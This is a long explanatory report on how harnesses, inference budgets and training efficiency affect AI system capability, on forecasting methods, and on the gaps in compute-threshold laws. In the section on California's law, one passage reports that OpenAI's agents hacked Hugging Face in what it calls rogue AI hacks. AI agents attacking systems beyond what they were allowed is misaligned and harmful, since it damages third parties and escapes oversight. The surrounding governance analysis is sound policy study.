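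In one run, a harness written by Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.9% by answering essentially every question with code or rules. This left almost nothing for GPT-5.4-mini to do, so the score reflects the program Opus wrote. That program would be useless for nearly anything else, including most real questions about what people think. It is specialised in a set of question formats, which is much narrower than a field.

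Specialising can also lower a system's scores on related tasks. When five of the builders wrote harnesses for Gemini 3.5 Flash, its average score rose from 76.1% to 87.1%, but 96% of the gain came from BigToM. Every builder's harnesses lowered the model's score on at least one of the other benchmarks.

### Advancing useful applications first

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that society should speed up the AI applications that would help it handle catastrophic risks. Their examples include tools for forecasting, negotiation, and verifying that parties are keeping an agreement. This is a form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls differential technological development, or advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

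The argument depends on a gap between what a model could do and what anyone has built with it. Closing that gap in a field takes work, such as collecting data, building a harness and finding a way to grade results. Companies and funders choose which fields get this work. If they do it early for forecasting, good forecasting tools could exist while no one has yet built comparable tools for the same model's dangerous uses.

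Better general models improve every field at once, which limits how long a lead in one field can last. That alone doesn't defeat the argument, which depends only on a difference in timing. On Nori and colleagues' cases, o3 alone scored 29 points higher than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released 11 months earlier. At that rate, the panel's average gain of 11 points equals about four months of progress in models. This is a crude estimate based on two models from one company, and it is probably too high for the strongest models, since the panel improved those least. Four months could still matter if a government used the time to set up a verification scheme that kept working after the lead ended.

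Many of the parts that help most are useful in every field. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes to the harness around GPT-5.6 Sol for a set of puzzle games. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other compacted its history. With both settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Neither setting is specific to games. Anyone who improves an agent's memory or code execution to make better forecasts will probably improve hacking agents too, if the work becomes public. The argument that a system can be made strong in one field alone is stronger for parts that are hard to reuse, such as a large collection of past forecasting questions with known outcomes, or software that reads declarations of weapons stocks.

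A more serious difficulty is that a good harness may help dangerous fields more than useful ones. Systems benefit most when they can write down a rule or check their own work. An attack on a computer usually succeeds or fails at once, so a hacking agent gets excellent feedback. A forecast about next year takes a year to check, and a negotiation has no correct answer to check against. Verification looks more promising, because software can compare a declared inventory with sensor records. If every field received equal effort, systems might well improve more at hacking than at forecasting or negotiation. Funders would then have to put much more work into the useful fields to keep them level with hacking.

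Some fields also have both useful and harmful applications. A harness that helps a model track what people believe and want could serve a mediator or a fraudster.

Developers can also specialise the model itself and restrict who can use it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) describes a model for life sciences research, with an access policy that limits it to eligible organisations. The specialist skill is in the weights, so this report attributes it to the model rather than the system.

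### Evidence that would settle it

An experimenter could test whether a gain is confined to one field by running the same model in the specialised harness and in a simple one, with equal token budgets. The tasks should come from the target field, neighbouring fields and at least one dangerous field. If a diagnostic harness adds 11 points in medicine and 2 in finding software faults, most of its benefit is confined to medicine. Ruling out small spillovers takes many tasks. If the two harnesses get different results on 15% of tasks, each field needs about 640 tasks to estimate the gain to within 3 points at 95% confidence.

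A harness whose prompts mention only patients and laboratory tests passes this test too easily, because it would be of little use in finding software faults. A fairer version would give engineers, or a coding agent, a fixed amount of time to adapt the harness to each new field before measuring the gain. *AI4AI at Test-Time* suggests that adaptation could be quick. Its builders wrote their harnesses from scratch and typically tested them on the sample questions only about five times. If adaptation is also quick for harder work, a lead based only on the harness may not last long, and data or access to institutions would matter more.

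The experimenter could also remove the field-specific parts one at a time. If MAI-DxO kept its lead without its medical roles and prices, the gain would have come from a general method.

Existing comparisons answer only part of this question. *GraphDx* (2026) runs each of three models alone, in MAI-DxO, and in a rival diagnostic system, with the same simulated patient, test results and judge. This isolates the effect of the agent's design on diagnosis but doesn't measure any effect outside medicine. Lin and colleagues' work comes closer to a test across fields. Their automatically tuned harness helped on command-line tasks but barely on software repair, though the gain may have been limited to the particular tasks used for tuning.

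## Can system capability be forecast?

Anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights would like to know what the model could do in harnesses that don't exist yet. Forecasters are used to extrapolating from training compute, so some have tried to express system improvements in the same unit.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise the score by the same amount without it. If a model trained with compute C scores as well with the improvement as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C.

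*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure to compare improvements tested on different benchmarks. One example involves a verifier that chooses among a model's answers to mathematics problems. Training the verifier on human marks for every reasoning step, instead of only on whether the final answer was right, raised the score from 52% to 60%. With the verifier trained only on final answers, a model trained with about 200 times as much compute scored 72%, a gain of 20 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain from the better verifier is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much training compute.

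The answer depends heavily on the slope of that line, which here is 8.7 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If extra training had helped only half as much, the same 8 points would have counted as a 69-fold gain, because halving the slope squares the gain. A huge compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that the improvement is very effective or that training does little for that task. On one mathematics benchmark, the straight-line method gives a 1.2-million-fold gain for fine-tuning combined with voting. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high.

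They sorted the improvements into five types:

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates, but none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
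| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on short coding problems | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A verifier that picks one of 100 answers | Over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training data | Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the improvements had gains above 5, and some above 20, while the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These figures come from papers by the researchers who introduced the improvements, and who had reason to choose flattering benchmarks. Step-by-step reasoning, for instance, brought much smaller gains when Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models.

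Some of these produce a new model rather than a system gain, because training a model to use tools or imitate a larger one changes its weights. The measure also can't be calculated for many of the most important harnesses. A bare model can't run a program or edit a file however long its developer trains it, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another in those cases, but they had little data to do this with.

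Even where C′ exists, it keeps changing as training methods improve. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. Earlier work, based mostly on older models, put the factor at about 3. If the newer estimate is right, a gain of 10 measured against one year's models could be much smaller when measured against the next year's.

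### Projecting the gains forward

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for the organisation SaferAI, Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024) tried to turn such estimates into a trend. They wanted to know how much more capable a model with open or stolen weights would become as people found better ways to use it. They listed about 20 techniques published between 2020 and 2023 and used their judgement to adjust each technique's gain to fit a hypothetical "average task".

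Lifland and colleagues multiplied the gains within each of the five types, but first reduced most of the later ones by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. They did this to avoid counting the same benefit several times, since two search tools are not twice as useful as one. Worked examples in the prompt had a gain of 26, and step-by-step reasoning had a gain of 3. Raising the 3 to the power 0.5 gave a total for prompting of 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45.

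To combine the types, they multiplied the largest total by the next largest raised to the power 0.6, the third largest raised to the power 0.6², and so on. By October 2023 the totals were 169 for training data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools, which gives a combined gain of about 45,000. The fitted trend was a tenfold increase per year.

The figure of 0.6 was largely a guess, and the result is very sensitive to it. Between May 2020, when the first technique appeared, and October 2023, the same totals imply growth of about 3 times a year if the constant is 0.3 and about 60 times a year if it is 0.9. Nobody can check the forecast against events, because the average task is hypothetical. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged these problems and mainly concluded that the data were insufficient and experiments were needed.

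A year later, Lifland (2025), in rough notes titled *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, gave little weight to the estimate of 10 times a year and reported finding no good data on how fast compute efficiency was improving on agent benchmarks.

### Forecasting scores from release dates

A forecaster can also skip the conversion into compute and predict benchmark scores directly. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) first fitted a straight line to the best models' Elo ratings over time, which came from a site where people compare two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict benchmark scores from Elo ratings.

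"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" makes two forecasts of how well agents would perform in January 2026. The "low-elicitation" forecast used 17 models in one simple harness, with a command line, Python and a file editor, and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The "high-elicitation" forecast added public leaderboard results from more elaborate harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one, although the best harnesses often used more inference compute too.

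| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the central forecast for reaching 90% was March 2026 with high elicitation (more effort on the harness) and January 2028 with low elicitation, a difference of almost two years. The gap was smaller on Cybench, probably because little work had gone into harnesses for it.

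Scores mentioned earlier allow a partial check of the software forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 74.4% to 76.8% in the minimal mini-SWE-agent and 80.9% in Anthropic's own harness. The low forecast was therefore at least 20 points too low. The high forecast was about 6 points too high, unless another system did better by January. The predicted gap between simple and elaborate harnesses was 33 points, but the actual gap for Opus 4.5 was about 4 to 6.

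The comparison is imperfect because Pimpale and colleagues used a different harness from mini-SWE-agent, and the token budgets may also have differed. Still, these differences alone can't easily explain a 20-point error. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method left out recent advances in inference compute, and developers were training newer models to reason at length and use tools. That training probably raised scores most in simple harnesses, which had previously done little to bring out those skills.

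The method had looked more accurate in testing, with a typical error of about 9.5 percentage points when Pimpale and colleagues used older models' scores to predict those of newer ones. But those tests used question-answering benchmarks instead of agent tasks, and some of the predictions were for only two months ahead.

A trend based on release dates also assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue, so it can't show what would happen if compute grew more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines such a slowdown before 2030 by modelling the time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, with investment in compute also driving algorithmic progress.

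### Separate ratings for models and harnesses

Pimpale and colleagues forecast an overall score for each level of effort. A more detailed method would predict how a particular model will do in a particular harness. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give every model an ability θ_M, every harness an ability θ_H and every task a difficulty β. The probability that the system solves the task is

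σ(θ_M + θ_H − β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The formula adds the model's ability to the harness's, with no term for how well the two suit each other. The same harness can still raise the predicted success rate by more percentage points on some tasks than on others. Ge and colleagues rate Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.61, the harness ForgeCode at 0.77 and mini-SWE-agent at −0.46. On an average task from SWE-bench Pro (difficulty 0.41), the formula predicts 95% success with ForgeCode and 85% with mini-SWE-agent. On an average task from GSO, a much harder benchmark about making programs faster (difficulty 2.91), it predicts 62% and 32%.

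To test the ratings, Ge and colleagues estimated model abilities on Terminal-Bench 2.0 twice, first from runs in a single harness, Terminus 2, and then from runs in all harnesses, using the formula to separate out the harness's contribution. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.974.

The high correlation is weak support for adding the abilities. The data had only about three harnesses per model, and one of them was usually Terminus 2 itself, so the two estimates shared many of the same runs. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of harnesses may explain the correlation. Across their four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 harnesses appeared only once. When a harness has run with only one model, its rating can absorb any interaction between the two, which hides it.

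Predicting results for unseen pairings of model and harness is a better test. Ge and colleagues held out systems whose model and harness each appeared elsewhere in the data, but never together. They measured how often the method gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Benchmark | Task's average success rate only | Model and harness ratings | Ratings fitted with the held-out results included |
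|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |

The method predicts unseen pairings well, nearly as well as ratings of this kind could. However, the baseline ignores which system is attempting the task, so much of the improvement over it may come from knowing the model. A baseline with only model ratings would show how much the harness ratings add.

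The measure also barely distinguishes between different formulas. In another test on SWE-bench Verified, adding the abilities scored 0.939 and taking only the larger of the two scored 0.937, though the two formulas have very different implications for how much a better harness helps a strong model. Other experiments found large interactions between model and harness, with Kimi K2.7 doing well in OpenCode but badly in Codex, which is another reason not to assume that abilities add up everywhere. Ge and colleagues expect the assumption to hold less well as developers train more models alongside specialised harnesses.

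The formula can't rate a model or harness that is missing from the data, which rules out most of what people want to forecast. It is more useful for reducing the cost of testing new pairings of models and harnesses already in the data. Before a new pairing has attempted any tasks, its predicted ability is about as accurate as an estimate from ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, the prediction makes little difference to the estimate.

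### Rankings and scores

It is often easier to predict which of two systems will do better than how well either will do. Ndzomga (2026) studied this in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, using results from eight benchmarks and 33 harnesses. The paper's method runs a new agent on a subset of a benchmark's tasks and uses earlier agents' results to predict its score on the whole benchmark.

Ndzomga measured the accuracy of the predicted ranking by rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is perfect. He measured the accuracy of the predicted scores by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. When the new agent's harness could appear in the earlier data, the rank correlation was 0.95 and R² was 0.90. When the harness was new, they fell to 0.92 and 0.65, and about 90% of pairs were still in the right order.

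Suppose three agents are forecast to score 55%, 60% and 65% but actually score 40%, 50% and 60%. The forecast ranks them correctly, but its R² is −0.75, so predicting 50% for all three would have been more accurate. A new harness can cause this kind of error by changing how scores on the chosen tasks relate to scores on the rest. If it affects the agents similarly, the forecast still ranks them correctly.

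Ndzomga's figures are somewhat high because they use the task-selection method that worked best on each benchmark. Averaged over all methods, the rank correlation for new harnesses was 0.87 and R² was 0.50. Seven of the eight benchmarks also had only two harnesses. The eighth, Terminal-Bench 2.0, had 23, and its rank correlation for new harnesses was 0.98 when Ndzomga used tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved.

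These results show that a system's performance on part of a benchmark can predict its performance on the whole, even with an unfamiliar harness. Because the new system has already run some of the tasks in its own harness, the results don't establish that models keep the same order across harnesses. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* gives a small counterexample. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one harness, tied with the stronger Sonnet 4.6 in another, and came last in a third. With 15 tasks, some of this variation is surely noise, since rerunning one unchanged system moved its score from 73% to 87%.

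Similarly, in Google's study of agent teams, a regression was much better at picking the best arrangement than at predicting its score. A company choosing between two products may need only the ranking, but a safety evaluator who wants to know whether a system will cross a dangerous threshold needs an accurate score prediction.

### Why budgets are easier to extrapolate than designs

Inference gain tends to follow a smoother curve than system gain, because the budget can grow gradually while the model and harness stay the same. Each task may still go abruptly from failure to success, but different tasks do so at different budgets. Suppose the budgets needed for 1,000 tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100,000 to 1 billion tokens. The score then rises by 25 percentage points with every tenfold increase in budget. An evaluator who has measured the curve up to 10 million tokens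 can make a reasonable estimate of the score at 20 million. Estimates get worse at much larger budgets, where the model may get stuck or run out of tasks it can solve.

A new harness design can lower the budget needed for many tasks at once, or make impossible tasks possible. Access to a shell did this for strong models in machine-learning competitions, and two changes to how a harness handled memory tripled OpenAI's score on a set of puzzle games. Measuring the old harness at larger budgets would not have predicted either improvement, or when someone would think of it.

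Many separate inventions can still add up to a fairly steady trend, and Lifland and colleagues relied on this. The average over many tasks and years is therefore easier to forecast than next year's score on one task. But a steady trend is little reassurance about a particular dangerous capability, which might depend on a single missing component.

### What a forecast has to fix in advance

A forecast that "AI will score 80% on this benchmark by 2028" could turn out right or wrong for reasons its author never considered. A more useful forecast would be: "On 1 December 2027, these released weights will solve 60% to 75% of these 500 tasks, with one submission and at most 10 million tokens per task, in the best harness three engineers can build in two weeks without seeing the tasks."

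Naming the weights in a forecast separates progress in harnesses from progress in models. The forecast also needs a numerical budget, because changing the budget can alter the measured trend as well as the score, as AISI found when it raised its token limit on hacking tasks. Harness effort is harder to define, but if the forecast only specifies "a good harness", its author can attribute a low score to poor engineering. Specifying the number of engineer-weeks and ruling out tuning on the test questions would at least allow someone to repeat the exercise.

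A forecast of system capability has to specify a date for the harness as well as for the model. A company with a fixed product may want to know how next year's models will perform in the harness it already has. Someone releasing weights needs to know how the same model will perform in later harnesses, because other people will keep improving them. Researchers could measure the effect of those improvements directly by running the same open-weight model every year in the best harness then available, on tasks they keep private. They would need to run it at both the original token budget and a larger one, to tell whether gains came from better harness design or from using more tokens.

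## Which capable systems do compute thresholds miss?

Several governments use the amount of computation used in training to decide which models need extra scrutiny. A developer knows roughly what that figure will be when planning a training run, but nobody knows then what harnesses people will later build around the model. These rules can miss a capable system if its harness and token budget make up for a modest model, or if its developer has found a way to train a strong model with little computation.

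### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the developer of any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this class by default once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must then test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission estimates that a training run of this size costs tens of millions of euros.

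The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold as training methods and hardware improve. The 2026 amendments to the Act left the threshold at 10²⁵, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The total includes compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, but not compute used after the developer deploys the model.

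Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of further training. Building a better harness involves no training, so it can't take a company over this threshold.

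California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law took effect in January 2026, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with revenues above $500 million, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

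New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used the 10²⁶ line for models with a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered some cheaper models trained to imitate these, a technique called distillation. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

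Even when a model exceeds the compute threshold, California may not learn of an incident involving it. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The reporting threshold depends mainly on harm, so a different compute threshold would not have changed the outcome. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, California announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

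### A billion tokens on one task

Compute thresholds count training compute, which doesn't include harnesses, search engines or the tokens a system uses after release. In a post written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which scores much higher with tools than without them, even though its training compute is the same.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions scaffolding as one way a model below the compute threshold could pose a systemic risk. The criteria for classifying a smaller model as posing a systemic risk also include the tools it can use. The Commission could therefore act on a modest model that good scaffolding had made dangerous, but it would first have to find out about the system.

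A limit on inference compute would be hard to set. Suppose a system spends a billion tokens on one task, using a model with 100 billion active weights, the weights that take part in computing each token. At two operations per active weight per token, the task uses

2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is 1/50,000 of the EU threshold and 1/500,000 of California's. Even Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which used six times as many tokens, would be far below both thresholds. The rule of thumb leaves out the extra compute needed to process very long inputs, but that would matter here only if it multiplied the total by thousands.

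A law that applied the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold to each run would therefore miss both tasks. A much lower threshold could catch them, but an operator could split a long task into many smaller runs to stay under it. Adding up all of an operator's runs would prevent this, but it would also catch harmless services. A chatbot that answers a million questions with 1,000 tokens each uses the same 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP as the billion-token task.

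### Ord's argument

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that extra inference compute can make a model below a compute threshold as capable as models above it. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute.

The example fits an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson, cited by Ord, that ten times more inference compute improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more training compute. Four tenfold increases would then equal 81 to 10,000 times more training compute, a range that includes the factor of 1,000 in Ord's example. But the ratio would have to hold over four orders of magnitude, and Ord notes that gains often level off after a few. He expects companies to keep raising that limit. OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest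 reasoning model.

Few users could afford such a large increase on every task. Ord therefore expects the first threat to come from someone who uses it on a few important tasks. This pattern is worrying because someone who wants to misuse a system for one dangerous result has to pay for the increase only once.

Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon thresholds. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from extra inference, so he thinks the most capable systems will probably still rely on large amounts of compute. He also notes that the EU's code of practice already requires developers of the most advanced models to consider inference compute when they assess risk. This helps with models above the threshold but doesn't cover those below it.

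He is also concerned about systems that companies keep for their own use, because he reads the EU Act as applying only once a model is on the European market. But *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover some models that no one outside the company can use.

### The Inference Gap

Caparelli Piochi (2026), in *The Inference Gap*, develops Ord's worry into three separate gaps:

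- A developer can combine a model below the threshold with a large inference budget and match frontier systems without the extra scrutiny.
- A safety evaluation at one inference budget can't show what the same model will do at a larger one.
- Auditors often can't see a model's reasoning, and the reasoning they do see may not reflect what produced the answer.

The AI Security Institute's hacking tests provide good evidence for the second gap, since a higher token limit greatly increased the measured time horizon. The third gap concerns oversight more than capability and would remain even if every model were above the threshold.

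The evidence for the first gap is weaker. Caparelli Piochi's example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after training with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold. But o1 also reasons at length before it answers, so extra inference can't explain how R1 matched it with so little training compute. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute. R1 shows that a model below the threshold can be very capable, but efficient training probably explains much of that capability.

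Caparelli Piochi adds that the total inference compute of agents can far exceed the compute used to train their model. This can hold for all the work a model ever does, but not for any ordinary task. Each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, so a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have to process 30 trillion, or 30,000 tasks of a billion tokens each, before its inference compute matched its training compute.

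The paper proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget they allow, test dangerous capabilities at that budget and keep full reasoning logs for high-risk uses. The first two would help with products that a company runs on its own servers. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi suggests a disclosure in the model's documentation instead, but that can't limit how much reasoning other people have the model do.

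### The exchange rate between training and inference

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) answers Ord in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a project from a fellowship at MIRI. MIRI's governance team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so it has a particular interest in whether inference could get around such a limit.

Ruiloba Portilla collected public results on four benchmarks of science, mathematics, expert knowledge and long documents. He grouped the runs by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each group. The gain from each additional token shrank as token use grew, and scores eventually levelled off or fell. This happened with models from every half-year he examined, though the number of tokens that gave the best score tended to grow over time. Models trained with more compute also scored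 higher at any given number of tokens.

He then estimated how many extra tokens could replace training compute. To score 70% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. He calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

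The difference in compute is smaller still, because each token from a smaller model takes fewer operations. If developers increase a model's size and its training text in equal proportion, as is standard, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third as many weights (1/√10). The smaller model then uses only about 4.5 times as much compute to generate 14 times as many tokens.

Real pairs of models can be closer in size. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train, but it has 5.1 billion active weights and the smaller has 3.6 billion. At that size ratio, a smaller model that used 14 times as many tokens as the larger one would take about 10 times as much compute to run.

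| Basis of the estimate | Extra inference needed to save a factor of 10 in training | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiloba Portilla's stated figure | 25 times | 1.4 |
| His token counts | 14 times | 1.2 |
| Compute, with the size ratio of the gpt-oss models | 10 times | 1.0 |
| Compute, with the standard recipe | 4.5 times | 0.7 |

The corrected figures suggest that inference can replace training more easily, which slightly supports Ord's argument. If the factor of 14 held for each tenfold increase in training compute, a 10²⁴ model would need about 3,000 times as many tokens to match a 10²⁷ model, fewer than the 10,000 times in Ord's example. But this extrapolates from one measurement, at one score on one benchmark, and the factor may not hold across the whole range.

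The measurement is also rough. Each group contains whichever models happened to use that many tokens, so the curves don't show one model at increasing token budgets. The token counts are probably totals for the test's 198 questions, which would be about 560 tokens per question for the larger models and 8,000 for the smaller ones. If so, the comparison is partly between models that answer briefly and models trained to reason at length, and that training changes the weights. Most of the training compute figures for closed models are estimates.

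The same problem affects the plateau. If weaker models write more tokens than stronger ones, average scores will fall in the groups with the most tokens, even if every model would improve with a larger budget. The AI Security Institute's hacking tests are better evidence because they tracked each model as its budget grew. Scores on short tasks did not plateau within the token limit.

Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that his data don't cover repeated sampling and filtering. This omission is important because a system with a good verifier can keep making fresh attempts after a single long one has stalled. His benchmarks also consist mostly of exam questions, and he doesn't compare harnesses. The analysis is therefore much more informative about a model that reasons for longer than about a complete system.

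There is stronger support for the finding that more training compute gives higher scores at the same budget. The two gpt-oss models had the same developer and release date, and the larger one scored higher throughout. It also gained about five times as much per additional token on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, though the smaller one gained more on a customer-service benchmark. Inference may be a poor substitute for training on the hardest tasks. If those tasks are also the most dangerous, compute thresholds would then miss fewer dangerous systems. The evidence for such a pattern is suggestive at best, because there were only two reasoning settings per model.

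Higher scores for larger models are reassuring for some dangers but not others. In hacking, defenders with a stronger system may find and fix flaws before an attacker with a weaker one can use them. But instructions for making a dangerous pathogen would be just as harmful if someone else had a better model, so the risk there depends on whether a system built on a smaller model can complete the task at all.

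### Strong models that are cheap to train

A model can also fall below a threshold because its developer trained it more efficiently. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

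*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. California's SB 53 also counts post-training, so most of these models would not be frontier models under that law. Anthropic would still have duties under the law if any of its models exceeded the threshold. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have done so.

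Some models trained with little compute are strong even when called once, without an elaborate system around them, so an evaluator can discover their capability with a simple harness. A modest model that gains its capability from an elaborate system may look harmless in the same test. Better training methods produce new models, so a regulator can lower the threshold before the next ones arrive. But a better harness can make an existing model more capable after its developer has finished every test the law required.

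Training efficiency may currently be a larger problem for a fixed compute threshold than added inference. MIRI estimates that the compute needed for a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold each year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would take between 1.7 × 10²³ and 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP a year later. Saving as much training compute through inference would take roughly 25 to 115 times as many tokens at Ruiloba Portilla's rate. Older estimates of training progress are much lower and would make the two problems closer in size.

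A developer can also combine the two by using a compute-intensive system to write training data and then training a small model on it, which moves the system's gain into the weights. The EU's total includes the compute that generated the data, but Epoch AI notes that current policies typically leave out the compute that trained the larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

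### A cheap first filter

A compute threshold can be useful without measuring capability accurately. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use it to identify models that might be risky. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator, and the model would then undergo evaluations and risk assessments to determine which precautions are necessary. They also want regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

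Compute suits this limited role because it is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training from the planned number of weights and tokens, auditors can check it afterwards, and it is comparable across companies. An evaluation can't begin until a model exists, and a thorough one takes many runs. But outsiders can't easily check the compute figure without the developer's records, and Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

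The filter works best if dangerous capabilities appear first in systems built on the largest models. Regulators could then find those capabilities before other people reach them with a smaller model and a bigger token budget. Anthropic's statement weakens this argument for a threshold of 10²⁶, since some models that advanced the frontier were below it. The EU's lower threshold allows for more gains in training efficiency, but perhaps only a year or two's worth at recent rates.

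A lower threshold covers more developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes a proposed US threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP because it could impose costs on smaller companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He puts leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times higher. If many of Anthropic's models are below 10²⁶, the proposed threshold is much closer to the frontier than his estimate suggests. He could still be right about costs, but his concern is partly about which companies have duties, and a revenue condition like California's could address that.

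Growth in training compute, however, is a reason to raise the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concludes that regulators will have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would keep the number of covered models small, but would miss more of the efficient models that a lower threshold would catch. Whether the threshold is raised or lowered, the compute total would still exclude harnesses and inference.

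A compute threshold is therefore more useful for choosing which models to test first than for deciding which are safe. The hardest case is an open-weight model below the threshold that becomes dangerous only when someone builds a better harness two years later. Under the EU Act, the stricter rules would apply to that model only if the Commission decided they should, perhaps after an alert from its scientific panel.

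## Who would be regulated if rules applied to systems?

Rules based on training compute apply to very few companies. Hardly anyone can afford the largest training runs, so regulators can track the companies that do them without burdening users, as Caputo (2025) explains. But anyone who can program and has access to a model can build a harness, so rules for systems would have to cover far more people or find some way to choose among them. European law already has separate rules for models and systems, but its rules for systems depend mainly on a system's purpose and much less on its capability.

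### Model duties and system duties in the EU

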